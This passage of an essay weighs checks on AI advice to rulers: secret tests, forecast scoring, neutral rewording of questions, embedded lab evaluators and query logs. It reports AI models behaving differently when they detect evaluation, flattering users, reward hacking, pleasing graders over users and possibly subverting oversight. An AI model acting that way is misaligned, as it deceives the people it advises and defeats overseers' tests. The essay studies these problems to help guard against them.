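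The ministry has to choose questions whose answers the model could not have read. An old campaign with the names removed would have been a fair test for an Assyrian diviner, but a modern model might recognise the battle from the terrain and the number of elephants. Unpublished files from the ministry's archive would be safer.

The test also has to resemble the real work. In the Colombian study, the models also wrote answers to another 737 questions. Two models, one of them among the fifteen tested, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with an expert's. No model averaged more than 0.45. The score penalises omissions as well as mistakes, so this does not mean that more than half of what the models wrote was false. But only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. The models ranked in almost the same order as on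 the multiple-choice questions. An easy multiple-choice test can therefore identify the better model while making it look more reliable than it is.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, much as Thrasyllus may have guessed what Tiberius had in mind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of evaluation and oversight. A model that detects a flattery test could be frank during it and flatter the minister afterwards.

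Realistic questions reduce this problem. In June 2026 OpenAI described replaying past conversations, with private details protected, to see how a new model would respond. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI found that this made models less likely to recognise a test. A ministry could do the same with its officials' old questions. Known-answer tests are the strongest of the old checks for AI, if the ministry writes them itself and keeps them secret from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

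### Scoring forecasts

If a king had scored his astrologers' predictions, he could have learned only that they had no skill, because the positions of the planets don't predict wars or plots. AI models do have skill at forecasting, and researchers can measure it.

A common score for forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An adviser who thinks a campaign has an 80 per cent chance of success and says so can expect a penalty of 0.16. If he says 100 per cent to please the king, he can expect 0.20, and if he says 50 per cent to be safe, 0.25. He does best by stating the probability he believes, which was not true under the king who gave ten lashes for one kind of error and one for the other. The prospect of a bad score does not change a model's advice, so scoring improves that advice only if the provider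 uses the scores in training. A ruler can always use them to choose between models.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

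Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the result, but the weakness is real. Dominus (2026) pointed out another weakness on a forecasting forum in August. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, and none of its 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well by staying close to the price, but there is no market price for a president's secret plan.

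A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points. A ruler should therefore choose a panel's members by their records and not simply add more of them.

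Rulers mostly ask what will happen if they do something, and these conditional questions are harder to forecast and score than ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

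Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. Kings may win most of the wars they start because they start wars when their armies are strong. A model could then correctly forecast that a king who attacks will probably win, even though attacking would not improve the chances of a king with a weak army. Alexander describes researchers studying this difference in a computer strategy game, where, unlike in a real war, they can go back to a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

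A ruler can therefore rely on a model's scores for questions such as whether a neighbour will hold an election by June, but those scores are much weaker evidence that the model can tell him whether to invade.

### Hiding what the principal wants

Bacon told kings to conceal their preferences from their counsellors. A ruler can do this with a model by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They took 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health, and turned each into statements such as "I believe that…" and "I am convinced that…". Three models answered every version, and two models graded the answers for agreement, flattery and similar faults on a scale of 0 to 15.

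Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored higher by an average of 24 per cent of the scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of handling the statements. The table gives their estimates on a statistical scale, where the numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

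| Treatment of the user's statement | Sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model answers it unchanged | 1.13 |
| The model has instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turns it into a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model turns it into a question first | −0.55 |

Rewriting the statement worked better than telling the model not to flatter, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original. In a related test, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, so a ruler would gain more by removing his opinion from the prompt than by hiding his name.

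A human clerk could do the rewriting. Suppose a prime minister writes: "As prime minister, I'm convinced that banning rice exports will bring prices down by spring. Explain why my critics are wrong." The clerk removes the mention of her office, her conviction and the assumption that her critics are wrong, then asks the model: "Would a ban on rice exports lower domestic rice prices within six months? How likely is this, what has happened in other countries that tried it, and what else could a government do?"

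The last part matters because a neutral question about one policy can still leave out a better policy, as when Assyrian kings asked about a single officer. The clerk should start a new conversation with the memory turned off, since notes from earlier conversations could reveal what the prime minister thinks. Even so, if only one country is debating a rice ban, the model may guess who is asking.

The clerk also gains some power, since he could slant the question towards his own view and the prime minister might never notice. She should be able to see his version next to hers, and on important decisions a second clerk could independently write another.

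Dubois and colleagues tested single questions written by a model, none of them about government, and did not check whether rewriting the questions made the answers more accurate. Rewriting also does not correct the bias of a model that its provider has trained to favour someone. But it takes almost no effort, and of these checks it has the most direct experimental evidence that it reduces flattery.

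### Outside inspection

Users usually see only a model's answers, but an inspector inside the company may be able to see how the company trained the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

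However, Anthropic can remove confidential details. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could also say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Unlike Sennacherib with his omens, readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it contained.

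On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning whether the models behave as intended. The assessors can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research can also publicly describe the limits it worked under. This is an improvement on June 2026, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

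Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil the promise.

Neither company's announced aims include detecting flattery or political capture. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest. It describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task properly), which is similar to flattering raters. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control or the training of their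 successors. It also cites earlier joint work in which models, as training progressed, increasingly favoured what the grader wanted over the user's instructions. This is close to flattery, though the model is pleasing the grader rather than the ruler.

Inspectors with access to training data would have a much better chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model than a government that can only ask it questions. But they work at the provider, so they do not see the system prompt a contractor wrote for a ministry or the documents an aide chose for the model. A government that wants protection from its staff needs its own inspector, who can read both without the staff's permission.

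### Protected dissent

Emperors had to protect officials who criticised them, and often failed to. An AI model doesn't need this protection, and a ruler can order it to object to every plan he makes.

Ordering a model to object to every plan can improve its advice by raising points that a friendly answer would omit. But the king can't judge whether a plan is bad from the fact that the model objected. Suppose half of his plans are bad. If an adviser objects to 90 per cent of the bad plans and 30 per cent of the good ones, his objection raises the chance that a plan is bad to 75 per cent. If a model objects to every plan, the chance stays at 50 per cent, and the king may learn to dismiss the model as Ahab dismissed Micaiah.

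The evidence on models as critics is mixed. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, telling a model not to be sycophantic helped, but less than rewriting the question. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A second model may therefore approve a plan that rests on a mistake both models make. A critic from a different company is somewhat better, since models tended to be especially generous when marking models from their own company.

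A leader could get more from an AI critic by asking for specific objections that her staff can check, such as the three facts that would most damage the plan if true. She could also have the model rate every plan from 1 to 10 before it argues against any, so that a low rating is still evidence of a weak plan.

Models told to object can usefully supplement human critics but are a poor replacement for them. An official who risks his career to oppose a war shows that he believes what he says. A model has no career to risk, so its objection doesn't show conviction. An official can also speak without being asked, as Wei Zheng often did. Software can review a leader's plans every week unprompted, but only if someone sets it up and the leader leaves it running.

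### Records of what leaders ask

Almost every other check depends on records. Without them, nobody can score past forecasts or show that an aide asked the same question five times and passed on the answer he liked. A full log would include the question, the system prompt, the documents the model read, its notes about the user, the exact model version and the whole answer. An investigator would need all of this to tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the staff or the leader's wording.

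A log can remain secret, so disclosure is a separate matter. Bryson argues that people should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she put the prompt and the program's name on the slide, and she thinks leaders and experts should always try to do the same. By this standard, a president who quotes a chatbot should also publish his exact question. His opponents could then repeat it and try different wording.

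If disclosure is only voluntary, leaders will learn to keep quiet about their use of AI. President Lee posted an answer he got from Gemini and spent days defending himself, whereas President Trump gave no details of his own use, so his critics had nothing to examine.

But leaders also need to think in private. A president may want to ask what would happen if he abandoned an ally, precisely so that he can reject the idea. If he expects to read the question in a newspaper, he may not ask it, or may ask it on a private phone that leaves no official record. Foreign spies who obtained a complete log would also learn what he worries about. Companies face a similar problem, because their conversations with AI may become evidence against them in court.

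Korea's Joseon dynasty kept the historians' drafts from the king and compiled the annals after his death. A modern government could automatically log every official conversation with an AI and store the log where neither the leader nor his staff can delete it. A court or an independent inspector could read the log for a stated reason, and the public could read it after a fixed number of years. If a leader cited an AI's answer in public, the government would release the answer and the question at once. It could also immediately publish which models its leaders use and who writes the system prompts, since this reveals none of the leaders' questions.

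This arrangement would still deter some honest questions, and it would fail if the inspector leaked, as a historian's colleagues did in 1498. But the case for logging is still strong, because Krafton's chief executive was able to delete the conversation about cancelling the earnout before a court could see it. The case for immediate disclosure is much weaker, except when a leader uses an AI model's answer to persuade others.

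### A principal willing to hear the answer

No tool can make a principal act on advice. Krafton's chief executive got similar discouraging answers from ChatGPT and a colleague, and went ahead anyway. A neutral clerk, a panel of models and a perfect forecasting record would only have added support for the same answer.

A principal can also undo most of the checks by dismissing the clerk, ignoring the critic's objections or switching to a more agreeable model. Machiavelli's rule that an unwise prince cannot be well advised is too strong, but it applies here because the checks are meant to restrain the person who chooses them.

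The prime minister can make this harder for herself by deciding in advance what would change her mind. Before the clerk sends the question about rice, she could write down that she will drop the ban if the forecasts put its chance of lowering prices below 40 per cent, and give the note to her cabinet. A company's board can require its chief executive to do this, but nobody can require it of an absolute ruler. If the prime minister cannot name any figure that would make her drop the ban, she is looking for support, not advice.
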